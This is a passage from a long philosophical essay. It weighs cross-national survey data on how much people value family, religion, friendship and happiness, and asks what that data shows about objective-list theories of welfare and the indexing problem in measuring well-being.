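The World Values Survey asks people how important family, friends, leisure time, politics, work and religion are in their lives. According to Our World in Data's *Family is very important to people around the world*, which combines its results with those of the European Values Study, more than 80% of people call family very important in all but six countries. In *Putting the 'We' in Well-being*, Krys, Zelenski and colleagues found that family came first in every country, based on answers from 90,017 people in 60 countries. On a scale from 1 ("very important") to 4 ("not at all important"), the average answer for family was 1.10.

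Countries are hard to compare when the average is so close to the top of the scale. A man who would give up his career to nurse his mother and a man who rings her at Christmas can both tick "very important", the highest option. As the critics expect, Krys and colleagues found that people rated family slightly higher in countries whose cultures tie individuals closely to their groups, with a correlation of 0.56. The survey is good evidence that family matters to nearly everyone, but weak evidence that they all give it the same weight.

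For *Family First*, Krys, Yeung and colleagues surveyed 12,819 people, mostly students, in 49 countries between 2017 and 2019. Participants read statements such as "You are satisfied with your life" and rated from 1 to 9 how well each one would describe an ideal or perfect person. They also rated versions of the statements about a family. Krys and colleagues subtracted the personal rating from the family rating, so a positive result means that people idealised the family's happiness more than the individual's.

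The result was positive in 48 of the 49 countries but small, about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Differences between countries accounted for only about 2% of the variation, so two people from the same country disagreed nearly as much as two people from different countries.

The differences that did exist do not fit a divide between the West and the rest. For life satisfaction, the gap in favour of the family was 0.68 points in Taiwan and 0.62 in Japan, as the critics would predict, but it was also larger in the Netherlands (0.38) and Canada (0.32) than in Saudi Arabia (0.13), Indonesia (0.10) and Ghana (−0.03). Measures of individualism did not predict the gap. Relational mobility, which is how freely people can choose and leave their friends and partners, predicted it somewhat better. Across 22 countries, the gap was smaller where relationships were easier to change (a correlation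 of −0.45). This is weak evidence, because Krys and colleagues ran thirty such correlations and only three were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce one or two.

The answers may also reflect people's views about morality rather than about what makes their own lives go well. Someone may put her family's happiness above her own because she thinks a good person does so, without thinking that it makes her own life better. The words "ideal or perfect person" are easy to read in moral terms, and Krys and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have described the person they ought to be.

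A Pew Research Center survey came closer to asking about welfare. *What Makes Life Meaningful?* (Silver, van Kessel and colleagues, 2021) reports how 18,850 adults in 17 rich economies described, in their own words, what they found meaningful, fulfilling or satisfying in their lives. Coders sorted the answers into topics, and family was the most common in 14 of the 17 places. In the other three, the most common topic was health (Spain), material well-being (South Korea), and society and its institutions (Taiwan).

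| Percentage who mentioned | Family | Friends and community | Religion | Only one topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 56 | 28 | 4 | 23 |
| United States | 49 | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Sweden | 45 | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| France | 32 | 12 | 1 | 46 |
| Singapore | 29 | 9 | 2 | 45 |
| Japan | 26 | 8 | 0 | 59 |
| South Korea | 16 | 3 | 1 | 62 |
| Taiwan | 15 | 6 | 2 | 46 |

The Asian figures for family are the lowest in the table, though they should be the highest if people outside the West valued family more. This is partly because many people in these places gave short answers, and someone who mentions only one topic has fewer chances to mention family. Silver and colleagues therefore compare the ranking of topics as well as the percentages. But short answers can't be the whole explanation, because the French and the Taiwanese were equally likely to mention only one topic, and the French were twice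 as likely to mention family.

Taiwanese people may care a lot about their families even if they don't mention them in a survey. Wolff and de Shalit's interviewees forgot to mention food, apparently because they took it for granted, and people may take their families for granted too. A daughter who regards looking after her parents as a duty may not think of it when a pollster asks what she finds satisfying. A South Korean father who says only "a decent income" may want the income for his children, but the coders have no way to know that.

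### Religion

The critics have a much stronger case on religion. In Pew Research Center's *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World*, a 36-country survey from 2025, 97% of adults in Bangladesh and about nine in ten in Kenya and Sri Lanka said religion was very important in their lives. The figure was 38% in the United States and 18% in France. A list without religion leaves out something that most people in large parts of the world consider very important.

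Most of the countries where religion matters little are in Europe and East Asia, so the divide is not between the West and everywhere else. South Korea has the same figure as France, and Japan's is only 7%. Latin America is mixed. Religion Unplugged's *Examining The Countries That Are The Most (And Least) Religious* (2023), which uses the World Values Survey, reports that about half of Mexicans call religion very important, while a third of Uruguayans call it not at all important.

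Western countries also differ from one another. The 20-point gap between the United States and France is large, though much smaller than the 79-point gap between France and Bangladesh. On Pew's open question, 15% of Americans mentioned religion, compared with no more than 5% of people in any other country surveyed, so the United States differed from other Western countries about as much as from East Asia.

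Some of that difference may come from how Pew asked the question. Pew interviewed people elsewhere by phone, but Americans answered online, and they got a longer version that also asked, "What keeps you going and why?" One American woman answered, "God is what keeps me going", and she might well have answered the shorter question differently. The wording can't explain everything, since Americans also rated religion as much more important than the French did when Pew simply asked how important it was.

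People of the same religion disagree too. Religion is very important to 92% of Christians in Kenya, 55% in the United States and 9% in Hungary. Among Hindus, the figure is 82% in India and 24% in the United States. So a philosopher in California who asks a Hindu colleague what Hindus value may get an answer that most Hindus would not give.

These answers don't show that people think religion itself makes a life go well. Religion can be very important to someone as a source of comfort or company. A recently widowed American told Pew that her church, along with her family, friends and her husband's coworkers, had helped her find meaning. Others may see religion as an obligation. Religious affiliation doesn't fully explain the answers either. In Brazil, Colombia, Peru and South Africa, at least a quarter of people with no religious affiliation still called religion very important, perhaps because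 they believe and pray without joining a religious group.

### Friends and community

The World Values Survey asks about friends but not community, while Pew's coders put friends, community and other relationships outside the family into one category. Australians mentioned these relationships most often and South Koreans least often, and the overall order of countries is nearly the reverse of what the critics would predict. Short answers are not the main reason, because the category's rank within each country shows the same pattern. It came second in the United States and Britain, seventh in Japan and Taiwan, and eighth in South Korea.

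A person can be very close to her relatives and have little to do with her neighbours, even in these East Asian societies, which psychologists usually class as collectivist. Taiwanese respondents mentioned their society more often than anyone else, at 38%, but many of them were grateful for convenient shops, public health insurance or democracy, which is different from belonging to a community. Only 4% of Japanese respondents mentioned their society, so the Taiwanese figure is hardly typical of East Asia.

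The coding also makes community hard to separate from religion. Pew's religion category includes attending church and belonging to a religious community. If the woman with the job offer said her congregation made her life meaningful, a coder would probably put her answer under religion, even if she goes mostly to see her friends.

A more serious gap is that none of the survey's 17 economies is in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East. The survey therefore can't show whether people in southern Africa care more about communal relationships, as ubuntu philosophy might suggest, or whether people in the Andes do.

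### Happiness

Hurka, Fletcher, Rice and Hooker all list pleasure, but people in different countries seem to want different amounts of happiness. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, 2024) combines the answers from the 49 countries with an older set from 7,167 people in 41 countries. In both, participants rated how satisfied with life an ideal person would be. In the newer set, 97% thought the ideal was to be at least a little happy, but only about 15% chose the maximum. About a quarter were below the maximum but did not want to be happier.

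People's ideal level of life satisfaction tended to be higher in countries that were more Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The correlation was 0.56, and 0.51 after Krys and colleagues adjusted for how satisfied people actually were. The average ideal was 7.90 out of 9 in Iceland and 5.32 in Japan.

Nearly everyone wants some happiness, so this difference seems to be about how much people value it, though part of it may come from what they take satisfaction to mean. Krys and colleagues point out that being satisfied may conflict with the Japanese value of constant self-improvement. A Japanese student who gives the ideal person a 5 may be objecting to complacency rather than to happiness.

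The choice of questions also affects which countries appear to be doing well. Many earlier studies found that people are happier in individualist countries, but they mostly measured personal life satisfaction. Krys, Zelenski and colleagues asked 2,036 students in 12 countries about four kinds of happiness. *Personal Life Satisfaction as a Measure of Societal Happiness* (Krys et al., 2020) repeated the exercise with 13,009 people in 50 countries. In these studies, "interdependent happiness" means living in harmony with others and having a quiet, ordinary life. A typical statement is "You can do what you want without causing problems for other people."

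| Correlation with individualism | 12 countries | 50 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Own life satisfaction | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Own interdependent happiness | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Family's life satisfaction | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Family's interdependent happiness | 0.35 | 0.06 |

In both studies, the link with individualism is strongest for a person's own life satisfaction and weakest for the family's interdependent happiness. This is decent evidence that individualist countries' advantage depends partly on the measure. The studies differ on the reason. In the smaller one, asking about the family instead of the individual made almost no difference to life satisfaction, while asking about harmony made a large difference. In the larger study, asking about the family mattered more. The studies measured individualism differently, and twelve countries are too few to settle the question.

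Neither study found a reliable advantage for collectivist countries, even when measuring the family's interdependent happiness. In the smaller study, differences between countries accounted for 15% of the variation in people's own life satisfaction but only 2% of the variation in their family's interdependent happiness. Students rated their own families, and their ratings suggest that families were doing about equally well in every country studied.

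### Why the comparisons are uncertain

Every cross-national survey depends on translation. Krys and his collaborators asked each national team to translate the instructions into the local language and then have them translated back into English, which exposes many mistakes. Back-translation does not help when a correctly translated word covers different things in different countries. "Family" may mean two parents and a child in one country and forty relatives in another. Krys, Yeung and colleagues left the word undefined because they thought a single definition would be culturally insensitive. That was reasonable, but it means participants who gave the same rating may have had very different groups of people in mind.

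People also judge themselves by local standards, which psychologists call the reference-group effect. A woman who visits her parents once a week may say that family is only rather important to her if everyone in her town visits daily, but she may call herself devoted if most people there visit twice a year. If everyone compares themselves with their neighbours, national averages will look similar even when people live quite differently. Some of the apparent agreement about family could come from this effect.

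Some groups also tend to avoid the ends of a rating scale, so Krys, Yeung and colleagues subtracted one rating from another. Hungarian participants gave the ideal family's life satisfaction an average of 7.70 and the individual's 7.56, a difference of 0.14. Japanese participants rated both lower, at 5.94 and 5.32, but the difference in favour of the family was larger, at 0.62.

Subtracting the individual's rating from the family's works if the Japanese participants marked everything about two points lower. It works less well if they used a narrower part of the scale, because that also shrinks the gap. The top of the scale limits the gap too, because someone who gives the individual a 9 can't give the family more. This may have reduced the gap in countries with high ratings, such as Iceland, but it can't explain the lack of a gap in Ghana, where ratings were low.

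In the 49-country study, student samples made up 83% of the data on average. Most students were probably thinking of the family they grew up in. In Pew's survey of Australian adults, 70% of people aged 30 to 49 mentioned family, compared with fewer than half of those under 30. Students in Lagos and Warsaw may also have more in common with each other than their grandparents do, which would make the countries look more alike than they are. Surveys with nationally representative samples, such as Pew's and the Global Flourishing Study, avoid this problem.

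Survey answers can also depend on when people are asked. diaNEOsis, a Greek research organisation, reports that six in ten Greeks now call politics very or somewhat important to them, about double the share in 2017. Each round of the World Values Survey takes years to complete. According to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*, the eighth began in January 2024 and was due to run through 2026. Two countries' results can therefore differ partly because interviewers reached one before an election or a crisis. Attitudes to family and religion probably change more slowly than attitudes to politics.

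Differences within a country can be larger than differences between countries, so national averages are a poor guide to how much any one person values friends and community. In Greece, 37% of adults under 30 mentioned friends and community, compared with 5% of those aged 65 and over. That 32-point gap is wider than the 25-point gap between Australia and South Korea. In Canada, 29% of people on the left mentioned friends and community, compared with 11% on the right.

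Religion is different because the gaps between countries are so wide. More educated Greeks are 16 percentage points less likely than other Greeks to call religion very important, a substantial gap but much smaller than the 90 points between Bangladesh and Japan. Even so, someone advising the woman with the job offer would learn more from knowing that she goes to church every Sunday than from knowing her nationality.

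### Different weights or different lists

Most of the differences above are probably differences of weight or form. Hardly any World Values Survey respondents say family is unimportant, and people who don't mention their friends to a pollster may still value them. Religion is the best candidate for a disagreement about what belongs on the list, since some people say it is not at all important. But a Uruguayan who gives that answer may just think there is no God, and could still accept a conditional entry for religion like Chappell's.

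Ratings of importance are also a poor way to find weights, because people can call everything very important. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Szembrot (2014) had about 4,600 Americans choose between options that offered more of some aspects of well-being and less of others. The choices show how much people value a small increase in one aspect relative to a small increase in another. For example, if a group splits evenly between one more step of family life and two more steps of achievement, it values a step of family life about twice as much as a step of achievement.

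Benjamin and colleagues estimated high weights for aspects related to family, health, security, personal values, freedom, happiness and life satisfaction. The choices were hypothetical, and the study covered only one country. That country is very individualist, yet its people still gave family a lot of weight.

A study that could tell differences of list from differences of weight would combine these choices with Hooker's comparison of two lives. For worship, it might go like this in each country:

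1. Describe two lives for one person that are alike except that one contains regular worship. Ask which is better for her, and allow the answer "neither".
2. Ask the same question again, on the supposition that God exists.
3. Ask those who think that worship makes her life better to choose between more worship and more of other goods.
4. Ask separately whether she has a duty to worship.

If Uruguayans and Bangladeshis both answered that the life with worship was better, but made different choices at the third step, they would differ in how much weight they give worship. If the Uruguayans first answered "neither" but changed their answer when asked to suppose that God exists, the two groups would disagree about God rather than welfare. They would disagree about whether worship belongs on the list of things that make a life go well only if the Uruguayans answered "neither" both times. The fourth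 question would help keep people's views about duty out of their answers to the other three.

Asking people to choose between two things avoids their habits in using rating scales, but their choices depend on what they already have. A Bangladeshi woman who prays five times a day might choose more money over more prayer, even if prayer is the most valuable thing in her life. Researchers would also have to ask her which of the two she would rather lose.

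## Whether being widely valued makes something a welfare good

Surveys show that people nearly everywhere value family, while religion matters a great deal to most people in some countries and to few in others. These results alone can't settle what belongs on an objective list, because objective-list theories hold that certain things are good for people whatever they think of them. A philosopher who lists worship would have to say that if everyone in Bangladesh lost interest in it, their lives would lack something good. Leaving worship off the list means saying that it isn't good in itself for Bangladeshis today, although nearly all of them call religion very important.

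Popular opinion can still be evidence of what makes a life go well. Someone who has prayed every day for forty years probably knows something about what prayer does for a life. Her opinion is weaker evidence if she would hold it even if prayer did her no good.

### Agreement between traditions

The argument from convergence treats agreement as a sign that people have noticed something real. Applied to worship, it goes like this:

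1. Many traditions that developed separately treat worship as part of a good life.
2. They are unlikely to agree about this by accident.
3. The best explanation is that people in each tradition noticed a real good.
4. So worship is probably a welfare good.

The strength of this argument depends on whether traditions came to value worship independently, and whether they are more likely to value it if it is a welfare good. Suppose, for illustration, that a tradition has an 80% chance of valuing worship if worship is a welfare good and a 40% chance if it isn't. Each independent tradition that values worship then doubles the odds that it is a welfare good, so five multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32. If four of the five copied the fifth, the odds only double. If a tradition had an 80% chance of valuing worship either way, a hundred traditions wouldn't change the odds.

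Judaism, Christianity and Islam share too much history to count as three independent pieces of evidence, but people in the Andes and in early China began to worship without contact with any of them. The harder problem is that worship might have spread for reasons other than being good for the worshipper. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance are selective* (Bulbulia, Davis and colleagues, 2026) discusses the view that religion evolved because it helped people cooperate. On this view, people who take part in demanding rituals show that they are committed to the group and become more predictable partners. If that is right, people would have come to value worship even if it added nothing to their lives beyond the benefits of cooperation.

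The traditions also agree less than they seem to. A Christian who thinks worshipping Christ is good for people may think worshipping an idol is bad for them. Her testimony supports one kind of worship, so we can't simply add it to a Hindu's testimony for another.

### Disagreement between traditions

The argument from disagreement starts from similar evidence and reaches the opposite conclusion. J. L. Mackie made a well-known argument of this kind about morality in *Ethics* (1977). A version for worship would be:

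1. If worship were a welfare good, people who knew enough about it would mostly agree that it was.
2. Well-informed people still disagree, and their views tend to follow their upbringing.
3. The best explanation is projection: people see in worship a value that their upbringing taught them to see.
4. So we have no good reason to think that worship is a welfare good.

One reply is that the disagreement may be about whether God exists rather than about welfare. Another is that philosophers with very similar educations disagree about whether knowledge and virtue are welfare goods, so anyone who rejects worship because people disagree about it should also be less confident in most of the short secular lists.

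List theorists can also deny that both sides know enough to judge. John Stuart Mill thought that the best judges of two pleasures were people who had experienced both. By that standard we should ask converts and people who have lost their faith, but there are few of them. In New Zealand, Bulbulia and colleagues found that only 2–3% of people who didn't attend religious services began attending monthly each year. The people who switch are also likely to be those the change suits, so converts will tend to recommend religion and former believers will tend to recommend leaving it.

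Disagreement should make a list theorist less confident that religion is a welfare good than that friendship is. But it doesn't show that believers are projecting, since we would expect much the same disagreement if worship were a real good that outsiders found hard to appreciate.

### VanderWeele's two criteria

Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, looks for goods that people already agree on. In *On the promotion of human flourishing* (2017), he defines flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good. He argues that, whatever else flourishing includes, it includes doing well in five domains: happiness, health, a sense of meaning, good character and close relationships.

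His two criteria for choosing a domain are that people generally view it as an end in itself and that nearly everyone desires it. A longer version of the measure adds a sixth domain, financial stability. People don't generally see money as an end, but it helps them keep the other goods. A Templeton World Charity Foundation page makes a version of the convergence argument, describing the five domains as goals that people seek across religious, philosophical and cultural traditions.

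VanderWeele classes religious community as a "pathway" to flourishing, along with family, work and education, rather than as a domain of it. Harvard's Human Flourishing Program still uses the same four pathways. The reasoning comes from public health, where the importance of an exposure depends on how common it is and how large its effects are. Many people belong to religious communities, and VanderWeele thinks membership has sizeable effects on every domain. The arts may have such effects too, but fewer people take part in them regularly.

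Religion's role as a pathway to health is a good reason to study religious communities, but religion is also an end. VanderWeele says that a religious person would almost certainly include communion with God in flourishing, and he offers the five domains only as common ground. In *Religious Communities and Human Flourishing* (2017), he adds that the major religions do not aim mainly at health or worldly satisfaction. A believer may therefore feel that calling religion a pathway to health leaves out its main purpose.

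Religion could easily meet the first criterion among believers, many of whom see communion with God as an end. It fails the second, because in countries like Japan and France many people have no desire for it. But a criterion of nearly universal desire is a test of whether people will accept a questionnaire. If half the world lost interest in knowledge, knowledge would fail the test too, and few list theorists would conclude that it had stopped being good for people. (One benchmark for AI models adds faith to VanderWeele's domains.)

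### Religious attendance in 22 countries

The largest test of VanderWeele's approach is the Global Flourishing Study, which surveys the same people every year. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first wave, which had 202,898 participants in 22 countries on six continents. The samples are meant to be nationally representative and range from 1,473 people in Turkey to 38,312 in the United States. The flourishing index is the average of twelve answers on a scale from 0 to 10, two for each of the six domains. For example, participants rate how much they agree with "I understand my purpose in life".

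People who attended religious services more often had higher scores:

| Attendance at religious services | Average flourishing score |
|---|---|
| More than once a week | 7.67 |
| Once a week | 7.42 |
| One to three times a month | 7.21 |
| A few times a year | 7.08 |
| Never | 6.86 |

In every country, the most frequent attenders scored higher than people who never attended, but the gap ranged from 2.33 points in Hong Kong to 0.15 in India, where it could be due to chance. Frequent attenders also reported slightly more pain and suffering. Adults who had attended weekly at age 12 scored 0.27 points higher than those who had never attended, after adjustment for other features of their childhoods. That difference was about one point in Poland, while the estimates for Kenya, South Africa and Tanzania were slightly negative and consistent with no difference.

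VanderWeele and colleagues warn that the comparisons in the table are purely descriptive. People who become depressed often stop going to services, which would produce a gap even if services did nothing for anyone. Byron Johnson, who helped lead the study, goes much further in the opinion piece *The global rise of unhappiness and how religion can reverse the trend*, presenting religious community as an antidote to despair among the young. The first wave of data can't support that claim. Later waves should help, because researchers can see whether attendance or depression changed first, but many participants have dropped out. In *Cohort update* (2026), Padgett, Cowden and colleagues report that 62% of participants answered the second survey and 54% the third. In Hong Kong, which had the largest gap, only 13% answered the third.

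Other studies follow people over time, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. In VanderWeele's review, people who attended religious services at least weekly were 25–35% less likely to die over the next ten to fifteen years. One of these studies found a 33% reduction. An unmeasured factor could fully explain that result only if it were linked to both attendance and survival by risk ratios of at least 2.35 each, beyond the factors the researchers measured. That is possible, but it would be a strong link.

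Bulbulia and colleagues found a narrower pattern in New Zealand. They followed 38,477 people who did not attend religious services, and estimated what would happen if each person's probability of staying away were divided by five. For someone with a 97% chance of staying away, that chance would fall to about 19%, so the chance of attending would rise from 3% to about 81%. They estimated small gains in meaning and purpose (0.085 standard deviations), sexual satisfaction (0.086) and forgiveness (0.075), but no reliable change in anxiety, depression, social belonging or social support. An extra hour a week of ordinary socialising did not produce the same gains, though the data on this were weaker.

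### Why the link shows only instrumental value

Suppose attending services does cause people to score higher on the index, which covers happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and money. Attendance would then be an instrumental good, because it brings about more of these.

The index could not detect any further benefit. Two women who give identical answers to all twelve questions get the same score, even if only one of them worships. If worship is good in itself, the worshipper's life is going better in a way that the index misses; if not, the equal scores may be right. The data would be the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine whether worship is good in itself.

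For the same reason, finding that attendance had no effect on the index would not show that worship was worthless. A monk who fasts and sleeps four hours a night might well score badly on health, but he could reply that he never expected prayer to improve his health.

Researchers could add a question about God to the index. The Global Flourishing Study already asks people whether they feel loved or cared for by God or a spiritual force. But if researchers added the answers to the total, they would be assuming that this feeling is part of flourishing, which is the point in dispute. They would also be measuring the feeling, whereas most believers care about whether God actually loves them. VanderWeele and colleagues leave spiritual well-being out of the index because the world's religions understand it too differently.

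In VanderWeele's review, social support explains only about a quarter of the link between attending religious services and lower mortality. The rest may be due to less smoking, more optimism or something nobody has measured, so it doesn't show that worship is valuable in itself. Even if faith itself kept people alive, that would show only that it was instrumentally good for them, because it gave them longer lives.

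### Family by the same tests

Family meets both of VanderWeele's criteria better than religion does. Nearly everyone says family is very important, and most parents would say they value their children for their own sake, not as a means to something else. Yet VanderWeele classes family, like religion, as a pathway to flourishing.

This makes sense if we separate an institution from the good people find in it. Marrying or growing up in a household is a pathway, while love between family members falls under close social relationships, which is a domain. But we could divide religion in the same way, with attending services as a pathway and communion with God as a component of flourishing. The difference is that nearly everyone wants close relationships, so only the good found in families makes the common list.

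In the Global Flourishing Study, married people averaged 7.34 on its twelve-question index, compared with 6.92 for single people and 6.85 for divorced people. But married people scored lower than single people by 0.39 points in India and 0.35 in Tanzania. Adults who remembered a good relationship with their mother scored 0.18 points higher than those who remembered a bad one, and the difference for fathers was 0.12. These comparisons also can't show that family is good in itself, although part of any gain from marriage could be in something the index already counts as an end. Two of the twelve questions are about whether people are content with their relationships, so if marriage raised both answers by one point, the index would rise by 2 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.17. However, the index counts that contentment as an end only because VanderWeele decided it should.

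The convergence argument is stronger for family than for religion because hardly any society disagrees about its value. However, evolution would have led people to care about their children whether or not having them was good for the parents, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The best case for listing family separately is still the comparison of lives, in which a first child seems to add something that a twenty-first friend would not.

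### Adaptive preferences

Even people who know a way of life well can misjudge how good it is if their preferences are adaptive, meaning that they have come to want less because their circumstances are poor or unjust. Amartya Sen's examples include a landless labourer who thinks only about his next meal and a servant who hopes for a few hours' rest. Such people may get what they want only because they have learned to want very little.

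Such cases helped change the mind of Richard Arneson, an American political philosopher. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) traces the change. In 1989 he held that welfare is the satisfaction of the preferences a person would have after calm, fully informed deliberation. He hoped that deliberation would remove the effects of oppression. But he came to think that some people are so badly damaged that they would endorse their narrow desires even after such deliberation. A desire theorist has to say that these people live well if they get what they want. Arneson found this unacceptable and became a list theorist.

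Critics of traditional societies often discount what women say about family duty on the grounds that their preferences are adaptive. Suppose the woman with the job offer says that nothing matters more than being near her parents. If her relatives would have cut her off for leaving, and she has never known a woman who left, she may have stopped wanting a career because she couldn't have one, which is a good reason to give her testimony less weight.

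The same reasoning applies to her brother, who works seventy hours a week and says he doesn't need much family life. Perhaps he could only find work far from home, his employer punishes anyone who leaves at five, and he can't afford a flat with room for children. He may have stopped wanting a family for the same reason she stopped wanting a career, so it would be unfair to call only her preference adaptive.

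Upbringing shapes every preference, including a professor's love of knowledge, so its influence alone isn't enough reason to discount one. It would be fairer to ask the same questions about both siblings: whether they had a real alternative, whether they knew what it was like, and what they would have lost by choosing it. The answers may differ. A daughter who faced violence if she left provides weaker evidence for the value of family duty than a man with an unpleasant boss does for the value of ambition. But this test also requires a view of which circumstances are poor, and people who disagree about welfare will disagree about that too. For example, someone who thinks family is the greatest good would consider a city deprived if nobody there lived near their parents.

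### Whether a good must be endorsed

Some philosophers give people's attitudes a much larger role by accepting an endorsement constraint, which says that nothing benefits a person in itself unless she values it. Will Kymlicka writes that "no life goes better by being led from the outside". Ronald Dworkin gives the example of a misanthrope whom others love but who thinks their love is worthless, and concludes that their love does not make his life better.

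Arneson rejects the constraint because people can fail to value something for terrible reasons. He imagines Samantha, who writes an excellent poem but denies that it adds anything to her life, because she has unthinkingly accepted a silly theory of art. It seems odd that accepting such a theory could stop the achievement from being good for her. In another version, Samantha loves someone who loves her back, but as a Stoic she believes that attachments make a life worse. She is content, though not because of the love. Arneson thinks the love is good for her anyway. He grants that she would be better off still if she valued it, but concludes that wanting or enjoying a thing is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to benefit someone.

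This is convincing about Samantha, but it doesn't follow that an atheist would benefit from sitting through a church service. Worship involves some reverence towards God, so a person who feels none isn't worshipping, even if she attends the service. A list theorist can therefore reject the endorsement constraint in general and still hold that nobody can get the good of worship unwillingly. Family is different, because a grandmother's love may be good for a teenager who finds it embarrassing.

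*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism*, which traces Arneson's change of mind, raises the concern that his view makes it too easy to justify forcing people to live well. Arneson accepts that such paternalism can be right in principle, but would limit it because autonomy is itself a welfare good, laws are blunt, and singling out people who choose badly stigmatises them. The paper proposes a compromise on which an item benefits a person only if she would not rationally reject it after reflection. This handles Samantha's poem well, because she has never reflected on her theory. It looks less promising for the people who first troubled Arneson, since they might reject education or freedom however long they reflected.

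If Arneson is right, a survey showing that few Japanese people value religion is weak evidence about whether religion would be good for them. The survey matters much more on Dworkin's view, because religion can't in itself benefit people who think it worthless.

### What people mean by a happy life

Psychologists have run experiments on what ordinary people mean when they call a life happy. In *Happiness Is from the Soul* (2021), Fan Yang, Joshua Knobe and Yarrow Dunham described characters who all felt good but differed in how they treated others. Children as young as four judged the nasty characters less happy than the nice ones. Adults' judgments also depended on moral character, but not on intelligence. Chinese participants gave similar answers whichever of two Chinese words for "happy" the researchers used.

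People in different countries also define happiness in similar ways. For *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations* (2016), Antonella Delle Fave and colleagues asked 2,799 adults in 12 countries, including India, Brazil, South Africa and Norway, what happiness meant to them. They mentioned inner harmony more often than any other state of mind, and family and other relationships more often than any other circumstances.

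These experiments are some evidence that people across cultures share more of a concept of happiness than the debate about cultures would suggest. They are weaker evidence that virtue or harmony is a welfare good. If four-year-olds already refuse to call a bad person happy, adults in different countries may agree because of a shared habit of mind, rather than because each culture has discovered that being a bad person makes one's own life go worse. The experiments also show how easily moral judgments affect answers to questions about happiness.

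### Hersch on policy without a theory

Hersch argues in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* that a government can't avoid these disputes by promoting whatever its citizens think is good for them. A theory-free account of welfare would have to be about welfare as a whole, give useful guidance and assume nothing about what welfare consists in. He thinks every attempt so far fails to meet at least one of these requirements.

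Hersch's main target is a proposal by the philosophers Dan Haybron and Valerie Tiberius that policymakers should rely on people's personal welfare values, meaning their values about how their own lives go. Haybron and Tiberius claim that these values are the best evidence available, not that they are always correct. Hersch replies that the proposal is unnecessary where all the major theories of welfare agree, as they do about health, because any of them would give the right answer. Where the theories disagree, he argues, policymakers need some standard for what welfare is to work out which of a person's values concern that person's own welfare and whether the person is right about it.

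The woman with the job offer illustrates both difficulties. She says she values being near her parents, but she may mean that it is her duty. Even if she means that it is good for her, someone has to decide whether to believe her or to call her preference adaptive. A policymaker could address this second difficulty with a rule about evidence, such as trusting people who have lived both ways, which may not require a full theory of welfare. But the rule wouldn't help distinguish her views about welfare from her views about duty.

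Hersch therefore proposes a compromise, that welfare consists of "endorsed veridical experiences". Something counts toward a person's welfare only if she experiences it (the hedonists' requirement), she endorses it (the desire theorists') and it really happens (the list theorists'). He compares this to three friends choosing a sport to watch. One wants a ball, one wants no physical contact and one wants teams, so they settle on volleyball.

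Hersch says the account only has to be useful, not true, but it still takes sides on disputed cases. Samantha's poem would not count because she doesn't endorse it. Hooker's sleuth, who dies thinking she has failed while the police use her notes to solve the case, would not benefit from her success. A believer's sense of God's presence would count as communion with God only if God were really there, so a ministry that wanted to include it would have to take a position on whether God exists.

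## Measuring welfare when people weigh goods differently

A government that had settled on a list of welfare goods would still have trouble working out who was worst off, because people who accept the same list may give its goods different weights. Two principles for comparing people look hard to deny:

- Dominance: a person who has more of every good than someone else is better off.
- Own weights: which of two lives is better for a person depends on the weights that person gives the goods.

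Economists have proved that the two principles contradict each other once two people weigh the goods differently. They call this the indexing problem because it arises when combining several goods into one index of welfare.

### Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana and Ben agree that family life and achievement are the only welfare goods. We can write a life as a pair of numbers, with family life first. Ana scores a life at 10 times its family life plus its achievement. Ben scores it at its family life plus 10 times its achievement. The two principles then lead to four judgments:

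1. Ana with (3,4) is better off than Ben with (2,3), because she has more of both goods.
2. Ben is better off with (2,3) than with (9,2), because he scores them at 2 + 30 = 32 and 9 + 20 = 29.
3. Ben with (9,2) is better off than Ana with (8,1), because he has more of both goods.
4. Ana is better off with (8,1) than with (3,4), because she scores them at 80 + 1 = 81 and 30 + 4 = 34.

Together, the judgments imply that Ana with (3,4) is better off than Ana with (3,4), so we must reject at least one of them.

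Ana's score of 81 and Ben's score of 29 don't show that Ana is better off, because the scores only record how each person ranks lives for themselves. If Ben multiplied all his scores by a hundred, his 29 would become 2,900, but he would make the same choices. To compare their welfare directly, a researcher would need an independent measure of it, such as a happiness rating, but people in different countries use rating scales differently.

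The woman with the job offer can avoid the problem when she compares her two possible lives, because she needs only her own weights. The problem arises when someone asks whether she is better off than her brother.

### Why having more of everything may not be enough

In *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, Fleurbaey (2006) discusses the problem in the work of John Rawls, who wanted to compare people by an index of "primary goods" such as income and authority. Rawls hoped the comparison would often be easy because better-off people frequently have more of each good. The economist Kenneth Arrow replied in 1973 that weighing several goods against each other is in principle as hard as comparing people's welfare.

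Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003) proved a version of the result about whole societies in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*. Suppose that in one society Ana has 3 units of family life and 4 of achievement, or (3,4), and Ben has (9,2). In a second society, Ana has (8,1) and Ben has (2,3). A statistician who saw these lives without the names would prefer the first society, because (9,2) has more of both goods than (8,1), and (3,4) has more of both than (2,3). Yet Ana and Ben would each prefer their own life in the second society. Choosing the first would therefore violate the Pareto principle, under which a change that everybody prefers is an improvement.

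Fleurbaey and Trannoy showed that such conflicts exist whenever two people have different preferences, even if a government compares only small reforms. They got the same result for the principle that it is good to transfer goods from a person who has more of everything to a person who has less, as long as the giver stays ahead.

Dominance is the less secure of the two principles. Fleurbaey points out that someone can have more of everything and still be far from the mix of goods that suits her. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2013), in *Liberal Resourcism*, imagine one person with 100 oranges and 1 apple, who cares almost only about apples, and another with 99 oranges and no apples, who cares almost only about oranges. The apple lover has more of both fruits, but it would be strange to say she is doing better. Ben with (9,2) is in a similar position because he has plenty of family life but little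 of the achievement he cares about.

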